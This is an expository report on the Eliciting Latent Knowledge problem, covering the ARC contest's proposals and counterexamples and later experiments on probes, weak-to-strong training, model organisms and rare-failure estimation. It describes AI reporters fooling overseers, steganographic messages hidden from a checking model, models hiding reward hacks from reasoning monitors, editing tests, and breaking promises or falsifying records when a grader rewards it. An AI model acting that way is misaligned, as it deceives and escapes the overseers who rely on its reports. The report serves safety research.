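The builder tries to extend human knowledge. AI assistants do scientific research and explain the results to the operator, who can then use the transistor trick and label it correctly. Christiano and colleagues let the builder assume that these assistants are honest and effective, which is generous, because nobody knew how to guarantee it. The breaker still wins, with much the same argument that Christiano used against amplification: gradient descent may find useful patterns with less compute than any process that people can follow. For example, a successor to AlphaFold,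 which predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less compute to train than a model that could explain why each protein folds as it does. If the assistants can't teach people everything the predictor has learned within the compute budget, a reporter can simulate the best-informed person the budget allows and leave out whatever that person wouldn't know.

The builder next proposes imitative generalization, which fails for the reason Christiano had already given. The Bayes net that predicts best may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", so people who adopt it can predict the video but can't say where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues call this *ontology mismatch*, a difference between the concepts an AI and a human use to represent the same world.

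The contest's judges worried less about an AI that thinks in atoms than about messy mismatches between an AI's concepts and people's, where neither set is simply higher-level or lower-level than the other. Large language models already contained a lot of computation that people couldn't recognize, and it was unclear whether this was unfamiliar thinking or familiar thinking that nobody had decoded yet.

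People might be able to decode such a net by studying it. If aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, along with a video of the result, we might match the program to everyday objects much faster than we could have discovered the program ourselves. But the builder still has to say how people would recognize the right match. A human simulator fits everything people can check, so this is the original problem again.

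### Penalties for the wrong reporter

Since labels don't separate the two reporters, the builder turns to how they work inside. Training can minimize

L(r) + λ · C(r),

where L(r) measures how often reporter r gives wrong answers, C(r) is a penalty for some feature of how it works, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, L is zero for both and training prefers the one with the lower penalty. The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always lower for the direct translator.

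One obvious proposal is to penalize complexity, since a human simulator must contain a description of how people think, whereas a direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the breaker can make the predictor larger, which lengthens the dictionary but not the description of human thought. Suppose, for illustration, that the human simulator needs a million parameters and the dictionary needs one parameter for every thousand variables in the predictor. The direct translator is then simpler until the predictor reaches a billion variables, and more complex after that.

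The builder can penalize computation time instead. The human simulator has to carry out inference in the human net for every question, but the direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already calculated. To defeat this, the breaker has to assume that this inference is easy for every question in training. Some possible questions are extremely hard, such as what an encrypted message says when you don't have the key. But the direct translator probably couldn't read the message either, so that question wouldn't separate the two. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that someone would find questions that are hard only for the human simulator, and they thought this counterexample left much more hope than the previous ones.

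A third penalty depends on when the predictor calculates the variables that the reporter uses. Suppose a thief puts up a false picture and leaves with the diamond, and the picture later rips. If the predictor works through events in order, the direct translator can answer "no" to whether the diamond is still there as soon as the predictor reaches the theft. The human simulator can't answer until the predictor reaches the end of the video, because its answer depends on whether people will notice anything. So the builder penalizes all the computation used to produce the variables the reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own computation.

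The breaker's counterexample is a more careful thief, who first makes the camera show a safe diamond for ever and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has tampered with the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show *either* that the diamond is safe *or* that people will think so would sometimes finish earlier than an honest reporter. If this ever helps in training, the penalty favours that reporter.

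The builder can also look for strange patterns across many answers. Suppose the vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond looks safe. The predictor has learned, but people haven't, that a certain pattern of memory access raises the chance of tampering to 49%. When that pattern is present, the diamond looks safe about half the time. A human simulator attributes half of those cases to a successful defence and half to tampering. It therefore reports each in about 25% of the cases with the pattern and almost never reports both, although two unrelated events that common would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator's answers have no such gap. The breaker can imagine a reporter that finds these gaps and alters its answers to hide them, but Christiano and colleagues called their argument for this "very far from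 watertight".

These rounds changed their view of the problem. At first they thought the core difficulty was finding any penalty that would favor the direct translator. By the time they wrote the report, several of their techniques seemed able to handle the simplest version of the counterexample, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. Every proposal had still failed the worst-case test, but the first had failed only because people can be fooled. For the later ones, the breaker also needed an enormous predictor and training questions that were easy for a human simulator.

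### The prizes

The contest offered prizes for partial solutions. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant would win $5,000 for a proposal that handled every counterexample described so far. The proposal didn't have to solve ELK, but it had to force the breaker to add something new to the test case. The centre offered up to $50,000 for a proposal that it hadn't considered and that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break.

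The rules listed nine features that a difficult test case could have, including a gap of any size between the predictor's net and the human's. A proposal had to work when all nine were present, unless the entrant could show that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

The standard also rose over time. The Alignment Research Center gave smaller prizes to four people for earlier proposals, and new entries then had to handle the counterexamples to those as well. One earlier idea was to detect hidden tampering by its similarity to visible tampering. As a counterexample, the centre imagined an AI first installing a device that cuts power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a preset code. Any small change to the plan then prevents the tampering completely, so no similar plan leads to visible tampering. The centre called this example extreme and suggested a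 milder one, in which a small early change unpredictably affects which later actions are possible.

In the first round, the Alignment Research Center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 (*ELK First Round Contest Winners*). By the end of the contest, it had received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 (*ELK prize results*). Nobody won $50,000. Most entries explored approaches the centre had already considered, but several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it.

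### A reporter that helps another AI

The most common proposal among prizewinners was to reward the reporter for being useful to another AI. This improves on the simpler idea of rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The rationale for the simpler idea is that if two situations have identical video, one with the real diamond and one with a fake, the human simulator gives the same answers in both, while the direct translator gives different ones. But a human simulator could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the video. Its answers would then vary a lot, but people would learn nothing from them.

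Many entrants therefore tried to reward *useful* variation. In the most common version, a second AI sees the reporter's answers and guesses the predictor's internal state, and the reporter scores higher when the guess is better. Honest answers should help the second AI a great deal. Random answers may contain the same information in principle, but extracting it could take more computation than the second AI has.

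The first counterexample is *steganography*, which means hiding a message in something that looks innocent. If every answer has two phrasings with the same meaning, twenty answers can carry any one of about a million messages. The reporter can give people the answers they expect and use the choice of phrasings to describe the predictor's state to the second AI.

It can also hide messages in its answers to questions that people are unsure about. Suppose the true answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 90% of the time. An honest answer then carries about 0.47 bits of information on average, because

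−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47.

An answer that the reporter can choose freely carries up to one bit, so a dishonest reporter can pass more information to the second AI than an honest one can. The Alignment Research Center thought that such ways of hiding information are essentially always available. Proposals that failed this way could earn only an honourable mention, because the breaker hadn't needed a substantive new assumption to defeat them.

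Other entrants had anticipated the problem. Some removed the information carried by the phrasing of answers, or asked only questions with a few possible answers. Some also required the answers to be consistent, so that the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. For example, a reporter that said the thief had left through the door couldn't also say that the door had stayed shut.

A reporter might get around these checks by hiding its message in its choice of a whole story. Many consistent stories fit the same video, and each could stand for a different message. Finding a story that passes the checks and carries the right message may take too much computation, but the breaker has to assume that the reporter can do it.

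The reporter could easily hide a code in its answers if some facts had no connection to anything else that people ask about. The centre's example is what is happening on the dark side of the moon, since the reporter could say anything about that without contradicting its other answers. Entrants could exclude questions about the moon, but they couldn't so easily exclude every fact that the video leaves open. When people can't rule out tampering, whether it happened is one of those facts, so the reporter could use its answer to the owner's most important question as part of the code.

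The centre called this "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption about the world" and gave prizes to the proposals that failed only in this way. All the proposals in this group failed the worst-case test, but those with better defences against hidden messages earned at least five times as much as the others.

### Can anyone put a price on an assumption?

The judges were in effect measuring a proposal by the assumption needed to defeat it. This makes sense in terms of probability. Let S be the assumption that a human simulator is cheaper than a direct translator, and let E be the assumption that a reporter can efficiently hide messages in consistent stories. The basic proposal fails if S is true. The improved one has a known failure only if S and E are both true. The improvement therefore removes this much of the known risk:

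P(S) − P(S and E) = P(S) × (1 − P(E given S)).

If S has a 40% chance of being true and E is true in half of those cases, the known risk falls from 40% to 20%. If E is true in nine-tenths of them, the risk falls only to 36%. An additional assumption reduces the known risk much only if it could easily be false when the other assumptions are true.

The contest had no estimates of these probabilities. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* claims only that the failures it describes are possible, and says that estimating how probable they are would also be interesting but is a different exercise. The centre therefore relied on its own sense of how demanding an assumption was when it decided whether the assumption was "substantive".

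That may be enough when one proposal is a repaired version of another, because the repaired version fails in fewer of the same situations. Unrelated proposals are much harder to compare. Sam Marks, who received the largest award of the first round, won a prize for an idea based on continuity. For example, in a series of thefts, a screen might go up in front of the camera faster each time, until in the tenth theft it goes up between two frames and people miss it. The human simulator changes its answer between the ninth theft and the tenth, even though the two are almost identical, and training can penalize that jump.

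This proposal fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in something like sentences, where inserting "not" changes the text slightly but the meaning greatly. The direct translator's answers would then change abruptly too. Whether this is more likely than efficient hidden messages depends on how neural networks represent the world, which is partly a matter for experiments. Logic can't settle the question, because either assumption could be true without the other.

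It was also unclear what counted as a new counterexample. Some entrants proposed penalizing reporters for using too much of the predictor's internal state. The counterexample to this was technically new but had the same structure as the story of the careful thief. The centre said it was ambiguous whether such proposals deserved a prize, though most of them had other features that required a more complicated counterexample. It admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and warned that failing to win wasn't a consistent sign of a proposal's value. A prize showed only that the judges knew of no easy way to defeat the proposal, and because the centre had limited time, some winners may have had simpler counterexamples that nobody found.

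The more serious problem with the standard is that it gave no credit for delaying a failure. In the invented example, direct translation is simpler than the human simulator up to a billion variables. If a new method made the human simulator a thousand times more complex, direct translation would be simpler up to a trillion variables. The breaker could still defeat the method by imagining a larger predictor, which the rules already allowed.

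Some entries proposed penalizing any reporter that could be easily adapted to predict human behaviour, since a human simulator contains a description of how people think. The breaker imagined a human simulator that had scrambled this description so that nobody could reuse it. Scrambling makes the simulator more complex, but it is still simpler than the direct translator if the original gap in complexity was large enough. A developer with one particular model would want to know how large that gap is. Christiano and colleagues noted that a method that works up to 10^9 parameters in their simplified case might work up to 10^12 in a real, messy network. The larger range might decide whether the method is useful for the next few generations of models, but the contest did not take it into account.

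### What would a solution buy?

Participants also found the standard hard to interpret. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one person asked for an example of a strategy that the centre believed would solve ELK and that failed only because it made the AI much less capable. Such an example would have shown what escaping the counterexamples looked like. Another asked whether ELK was already solved if one ignored how much computation a solution needed, since the counterexample to AI-assisted science depends on that amount.

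A third commenter had suggested training the predictor to use human concepts. Someone replied that this might make its predictions worse, so a developer who skipped the step could outcompete one who didn't. They added that the idea might work in practice if the loss was small and developers agreed not to build the more alien kind of AI. The objection depends on an assumption about how developers behave, which governments or companies might be able to make false. The contest nevertheless treated this assumption like one about how networks learn.

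Even a full solution to the contest's problem would have been only part of a solution to alignment. Christiano and colleagues wanted honest answers to plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room. They thought such answers could be enough to choose safe goals for a powerful AI, but only when combined with several other ideas that were still rough. They had also simplified ELK by supposing that the predictor reasons in one fixed way, whereas a real model might learn or make plans while it runs. They didn't know whether the simplified problem contained 50% of ELK's remaining difficulty or only 5%.

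In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe what they would do if they were given a powerful AI with little time to prepare. They would train many reporters, with different penalties and different data, and treat an action as dangerous if *any* of them reported tampering. A proposal can then be valuable even if a mild assumption defeats it, as long as it catches some tampering that the others miss. Two reporters with different weaknesses may be more useful together than two copies of a stronger one. But if the predictor is so large that every penalty favours a human simulator, all of the reporters could miss the same tampering. Christiano and colleagues thought the combination could plausibly work for the simplified problem but would almost certainly fail for large enough models that do their own planning.

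## What do experiments show about methods with known hard cases?

A counterexample shows that a method can fail, and experiments can't change that. But most of the counterexamples in the ELK contest depended on an assumption about neural networks, such as that they learn to imitate a human observer more easily than to report the truth. Researchers can test how often such assumptions hold in existing networks.

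The main obstacle is that ELK matters most for questions people can't answer, but an experimenter needs the right answers to score a method. Most experiments therefore use questions that people can answer, keep the answers out of training, and check afterwards whether the method recovered them.

### Looking for truth without labels

One early idea was to do without human answers altogether, since a reporter can't learn to imitate labels that nobody gives it. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which looks inside a language model for a feature that behaves as truth should. It works as follows:

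1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻).
2. Run the model on both versions and record its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each of them, and do the same for "No". The aim is to remove the difference between the two words and leave the difference between true and false.
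4. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the activations and gives each version a probability p of being true.

The training minimizes the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from assigning a probability of 50% to every statement. Across ten datasets, average accuracy was 67% when the researchers asked the models and 71% when they used the probes.

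A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth also fit. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version gets a perfect score, because its two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is always zero. This holds even if the property has nothing to do with truth.

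The proof doesn't establish whether training would find such a probe in a real network, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. They added "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews, and the probe often sorted the reviews by the added word instead of by whether they were positive. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probe tended to report what Alice thought, which is uncomfortably close to what a human simulator does.

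Contrast-consistent search therefore assumes that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, truth is the most *salient* feature left, roughly the one that stands out most in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) states this assumption explicitly. Although the proof showed that the method could always go wrong, the experiments showed that whether it does depends on what else is in the data, which a developer can investigate.

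### Models with a planted error

Researchers can more easily study whether a model knows the right answer when it gives a wrong one if they deliberately create a model that does this. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models on twelve datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. They trained probes on the prompts without Bob, then applied them to the prompts with Bob.

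Each probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best probe closed 89% of the gap between the models' scores in untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than its training questions.

This result is evidence against the pessimistic assumption that a probe trained where the model is right will follow the model's answers when it is wrong. But the models could already answer the questions before they were trained to make errors. Learning to answer as Bob may have changed them only superficially and left that knowledge intact. The models also shared their concepts with the researchers, so the experiment provides little evidence about ontology mismatch.

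*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, approached the problem from the supervisor's side by replacing the human with a much weaker model. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, mistakes included. They then calculated

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each word stands for an accuracy and the ceiling is what GPT-4 achieves after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 did about that well on standard language tasks. The figure rose to nearly 80% when the training also encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers over the supervisor's. On predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, however, ordinary training recovered only around 10%.

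The OpenAI team pointed out two differences between their experiment and the real problem. Future models will have read a lot of human writing and will probably be very good at imitating human errors, whereas GPT-4 isn't especially good at imitating GPT-2's. GPT-4 had also probably seen people answer similar questions correctly in its training text, and no such text exists for abilities that people lack. Both differences probably make the experiment easier than the real problem, so the 80% is probably an optimistic estimate of how well the method would work there.

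### Making the tests harder on purpose

Later methods did very well on standard tests. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced *internal coherence maximization*, which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On small training sets, models trained on these labels could match models trained on correct ones. But the paper also includes a task that the method should fail. The researchers asked a 70-billion-parameter model which of two poems was better, and counted the one that mentioned the sun as the correct answer. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

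Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues built a set of similar tests with more realistic traps in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They tried methods that use no labels, including contrast-consistent search, and *easy-to-hard* methods, which train on questions people can check in the hope that the result carries over to harder ones. The easy questions were about which of two numbers is larger.

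One test used school maths problems, each with a right and a wrong solution. The researchers picked one of the two solutions at random and altered it. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the researchers wrote that a character agreed with that solution. Most lost less than 5 points from extra punctuation, and less than 2 from a change of tense. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's opinion reduced accuracy more because it is more salient to the model, although they inferred the salience from the larger drop in accuracy.

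In another test, the methods had to label politicians' statements as factually correct or incorrect. The labels from all but one group of methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. When prompted for political leaning instead, every method labeled it correctly. A developer who had tried only the second version would have concluded that the methods follow instructions.

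The researchers also looked at rare failures, which matter because almost all the training examples will be harmless when a company wants to catch an AI writing malicious code. When 99% or 100% of the examples were harmless, only the easy-to-hard probe, whose training didn't involve the code at all, scored above 0.75 AUROC. It scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion.

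The theoretical argument against contrast-consistent search was right about only one of these two results. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" version is false and every "No" version is true, so subtracting the averages should remove the information about truth along with the information about the word. But the method worked about as well as on a balanced set, or better. The same argument applies if every solution is right, and in that case the method did get much worse.

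Canavan and colleagues then mixed the maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident on the maths and unsure on the opinions, but every method without correct labels was about equally confident on both. Combining many probes, or combining labelled easy questions with unlabelled hard ones, helped in some tests but not reliably in others.

The researchers didn't test weak-to-strong methods or models that deliberately interfere with the measurement, and they admit that mixing maths with politics isn't very realistic. Still, if a method fails when a character endorses the wrong answer, that failure requires almost no extra assumptions. In this report's terms, some counterexamples that looked hard in 2022 have turned out to be easy. The failures would also go unnoticed in practice, since anyone who needs these methods has no correct answers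 to compare with.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can read it to look for misbehaviour. People have long worried that if training penalises a model for describing misbehaviour in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the description and keep misbehaving. The ELK contest's breaker used the same idea in imagining a reporter that alters its answers to get past a check.

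Google found an example in one of its own small training runs, which was not part of any product. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe how a penalty for *reward hacking*, or taking shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

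Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

Suppose the 26% rise is a rise in the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The number that the model didn't mention would rise from about 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention would fall only from 89 to 80. So a developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse, and even someone who read every transcript carefully would have missed about four times as many hacks as before.

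Google also did a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks at roughly the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the change. The penalized model may have been trying to hide its hacks, or it may just have learned to avoid certain words. For someone who relies on reading the reasoning, the difference hardly matters in the penalized run. It would matter a great deal for predicting what a more capable model does, because a model that understands why it is hiding something could do so in ways that no one had penalized.

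Unusually, nobody designed this experiment to produce the failure. An ordinary mistake in a training pipeline was enough to create the counterexample, and most hacks were still visible at the end. This result supports keeping such penalties away from the reasoning, as Google says it tries to do. It is much weaker evidence about how far the hiding would go in a longer run or a larger model.

### Whose side is the model on?

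In training, an automated process called the *grader* scores a model's answers. The model may behave well because it has learned what its developers want or because it has learned what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned, as with the direct translator and the human simulator.

The obvious way to test whether a model obeys its grader or its users is to tell it that they disagree, but models can recognize this as a test. GPT-5.5 did so in one example and sided with the users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore uses further training to change what models believe about the grader, so that nothing in the prompt reveals the test.

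Researchers generated thousands of documents, such as blog posts, company memos and academic papers, that describe two imaginary worlds. In one world, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double, while the other world reverses these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each world and compared how the copies wrote code. The documents never describe how AI models behave, because a model might just imitate such a description.

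The researchers needed to put the grader in conflict with someone because an earlier experiment had failed. In that experiment, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it only that EU law prefers a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too.

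If R₁ is the share of code with single quotes when the grader prefers them, and R₂ is the share when users do, the measure is

log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive to changes in a habit that already occurs close to 0% or 100% of the time.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, from a version without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies at each stage, with different styles and different pairs of authorities, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the models' tendency to favor the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to everyone. The increase was clear in two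 of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed in the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

They then replaced coding style with a more important behavior, keeping a promise. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

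| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model would look very honest to a developer who tested it while it believed that honesty earned points. A second test, in which the model had to falsify records to succeed, gave a similar pattern. Christiano imagines a failure in which good behaviour depends on what the overseers reward, and these tests measured something similar in a real training run.

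The behavior in these experiments is only related to the hard case, though. The models weren't the released o3, which had safety training, and the evidence for the trend comes from a single run. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises, and having false beliefs about which quotation marks a grader prefers is very different from planning to deceive people over months. The fine-tuning may also have changed the models in other ways. For example, in the early model, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they all made honesty more prominent.

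### Built to misbehave, or found misbehaving

Researchers deliberately give some models a flaw and call them *model organisms*, by analogy with laboratory mice. The quirky models are one example. Researchers know the right answer for these models because they planted the flaw. But nobody knows how closely a planted flaw resembles one that would arise by itself.

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on model organisms. They trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and checked whether the method could identify whom each version was trained to please. It identified the grader and leadership versions in all four sets of tasks. It identified the user version in only one set, and in the other three that version leaned slightly towards the grader.

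The researchers attribute the wrong answer to the model rather than the method. The original model already favoured the grader, and separate tests showed that the version trained to please users had learned its preference least well. Their explanation is plausible, and the measurements did move towards users after the training. Still, a check is a weaker test of a method if a wrong answer can be blamed on the model being measured. The researchers also acknowledge that a small amount of training on examples probably creates surface habits rather than deep preferences.

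Two models trained by another group, Redwood Research, provided a better check. Redwood had rewarded them for any solution to a programming problem that the tests accepted, and both learned to edit the tests. Nobody had shown them examples of pleasing a grader, and Højmark and colleagues had no part in making them. When choosing a coding style, one model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. The other model's average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood had already noticed that this model seemed to absorb the training less strongly.

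Some models have a suitable flaw that wasn't created for safety research. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, whose Chinese developers trained them to censor politically sensitive subjects. Prompting the same model to judge its own answer was one of the simplest ways to detect lies, and it worked well. Probes were an alternative that took little compute. General honesty training made one of the two models somewhat better at spotting its own false answers but didn't help the other.

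This is more natural than teaching a model to lie about Bob, but the censored models show little sign of trying to avoid detection. They readily admit that their last answer was false, whereas the AI in a hard counterexample would answer the follow-up question as deceptively as the first. The success of self-questioning here is therefore weak evidence that it would work on such an AI.

Model organisms are more informative when a method fails on them than when it succeeds. If a lie detector misses a crude, planted lie, there is little reason to trust it to catch a subtle one, unless planting the lie had some odd effect. If it catches the planted lie, it may have detected only the features that made the lie crude, so it could still miss a subtle one. The o3 checkpoints and Google's accident avoid this problem because ordinary training produced the behaviour, but researchers then have no independent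 record of the model's actual objective.

These tests may also get harder to run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by implanting beliefs instead of stating them, and found no clear case of a model doubting the implanted beliefs. They aren't sure this will last. A model that noticed someone had tampered with its beliefs might behave well until it worked out why, and its results would then look the same as those of a model with nothing to hide.

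## Can the rare failures that testing misses be estimated in another way?

Running a model on a sample of inputs is a poor way to measure very rare failures. By the rule of three, showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion trials without a failure. Since the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center has been looking for ways to calculate such rates from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

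The Alignment Research Center once described its work as combining formal verification, which proves things about programs, with mechanistic interpretability, which studies what the parts of a network do. In 2025 it settled on a goal that is easier to check, which is to produce more accurate estimates of what a network does than one could get by using the same computing power to run it.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains how such an estimate would be used. Suppose developers build a detector that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. They search for the kinds of input that most often lead to catastrophe, then train the model to cause fewer catastrophes on those inputs. The first problem is that a model cleverer than the detector could fool it, as the thief in the vault fools the camera. The second is that training needs an estimate of how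 often catastrophes happen, and if they are rare enough, a sample won't contain any. Most of the centre's recent work is on the second problem.

### Three conditions, each one in a million

Suppose someone studies the detector and finds that it reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by running the model would take about 10¹⁸ trials, but sampling the conditions separately would take about a million trials each, or three million in total.

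Both figures are minimums. A million trials have a 37% chance of never producing a given condition. With a hundred million trials per condition, each would turn up about a hundred times, and the estimate of the product would typically be within about 17% of the truth. That takes 300 million trials in total, still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

Nearly all of this saving comes from the independence assumption. Suppose one input in a billion leads the model to attempt sabotage, and that sabotage meets all three conditions. The true probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. But each condition is only 0.1% more common, a difference too small to detect in a hundred sightings. Sampling each condition separately therefore can't justify the assumption. In the centre's example, the justification comes from understanding how the model, the detector and the inputs work.

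In his 2026 account of the Alignment Research Center's research, Michael Winer writes that checking neurons one at a time wouldn't rule out deception, because a single neuron can't be deceptive and any deception would lie in how neurons interact. He wants to break a model into pieces that are simple and also unable to "conspire".

### What "mechanistic" rules out

The centre calls the estimators it wants *mechanistic*, but admits that it has no formal definition of the word. The working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole model or in its parts.

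Suppose a network takes 30 bits as input and outputs 0 or 1, and a rough calculation from its weights suggests that it almost always outputs 0. Someone tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. An ordinary statistician would conclude that the network nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those hundred outputs as 1 and the rest as 0, so its estimate of the average output is 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million. The method is meant to force a search for the reason the network outputs 1, which the estimator can use once someone supplies it, though the estimate seems perverse until then.

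A mechanistic estimate can use random choices, but only to decide which parts of the model to examine more closely. The three-condition example is therefore only half mechanistic, because it samples each condition and assumes that the untried inputs are similar.

### The matching sampling principle

The *matching sampling principle* is the centre's conjecture that mechanistic estimators can always do at least as well as sampling. In its average-case form, it concerns networks with random weights. Let θ be the weights, μ(θ) the network's true average output over random inputs, and V(θ) the variance of that output. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error of V(θ)/N. The principle says that for any architecture there is a mechanistic estimator G that takes about as much computation as N runs and satisfies

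average over θ of [G(θ) − μ(θ)]² ≤ (1/N) × average over θ of V(θ).

Trained networks are harder because training puts structure into the weights that random weights almost never have, and this structure can mislead an estimator. Suppose a small circuit outputs 1 when (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) are both true, where each x is a fair coin flip. Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so an estimator that treats them as independent gets 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8, because both brackets use x₂. The estimator has to be given this information, which the centre calls *advice*.

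The stronger form of the principle therefore says that for *every* setting of the weights, there is some advice, roughly no longer than the weights, that lets the estimator match sampling. The centre requires the same advice to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, because advice for a single question could just state the answer, which would make the principle trivial. Developers also have to be able to find the advice. In the practical version, a second procedure runs alongside training, builds the advice as the network learns, and takes about as long as training does. This would roughly double the computation, which the centre considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

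Matching sampling is very easy for rare events, though. If a catastrophe has probability p, an estimator that always answers "zero" has a squared error of p², while N samples have an expected squared error of about p/N. Always answering zero is therefore more accurate whenever N is below 1/p. For a one-in-a-billion catastrophe and a million samples, its squared error is a thousand times smaller than sampling's, yet it gives the developer no information about the risk. The centre hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. The principle doesn't guarantee this, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

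### What the estimators can do so far

The centre's first experiment, reported in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), used three small language models with one, two and four layers. It estimated how often random text would make each model produce a particular next word or word fragment. Wu and Hilton chose outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured those probabilities with about 4.3 billion runs, and then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

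One approach, *importance sampling*, looks for inputs that make the output likely and corrects the estimate for having favoured them. The other, *activation extrapolation*, estimates the probability without finding any such input. In its better version, Wu and Hilton split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treated the parts as independent. This let them combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turned 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

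Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton stayed interested in the other approach, despite its worse results, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a suitable input. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash function's output as random.

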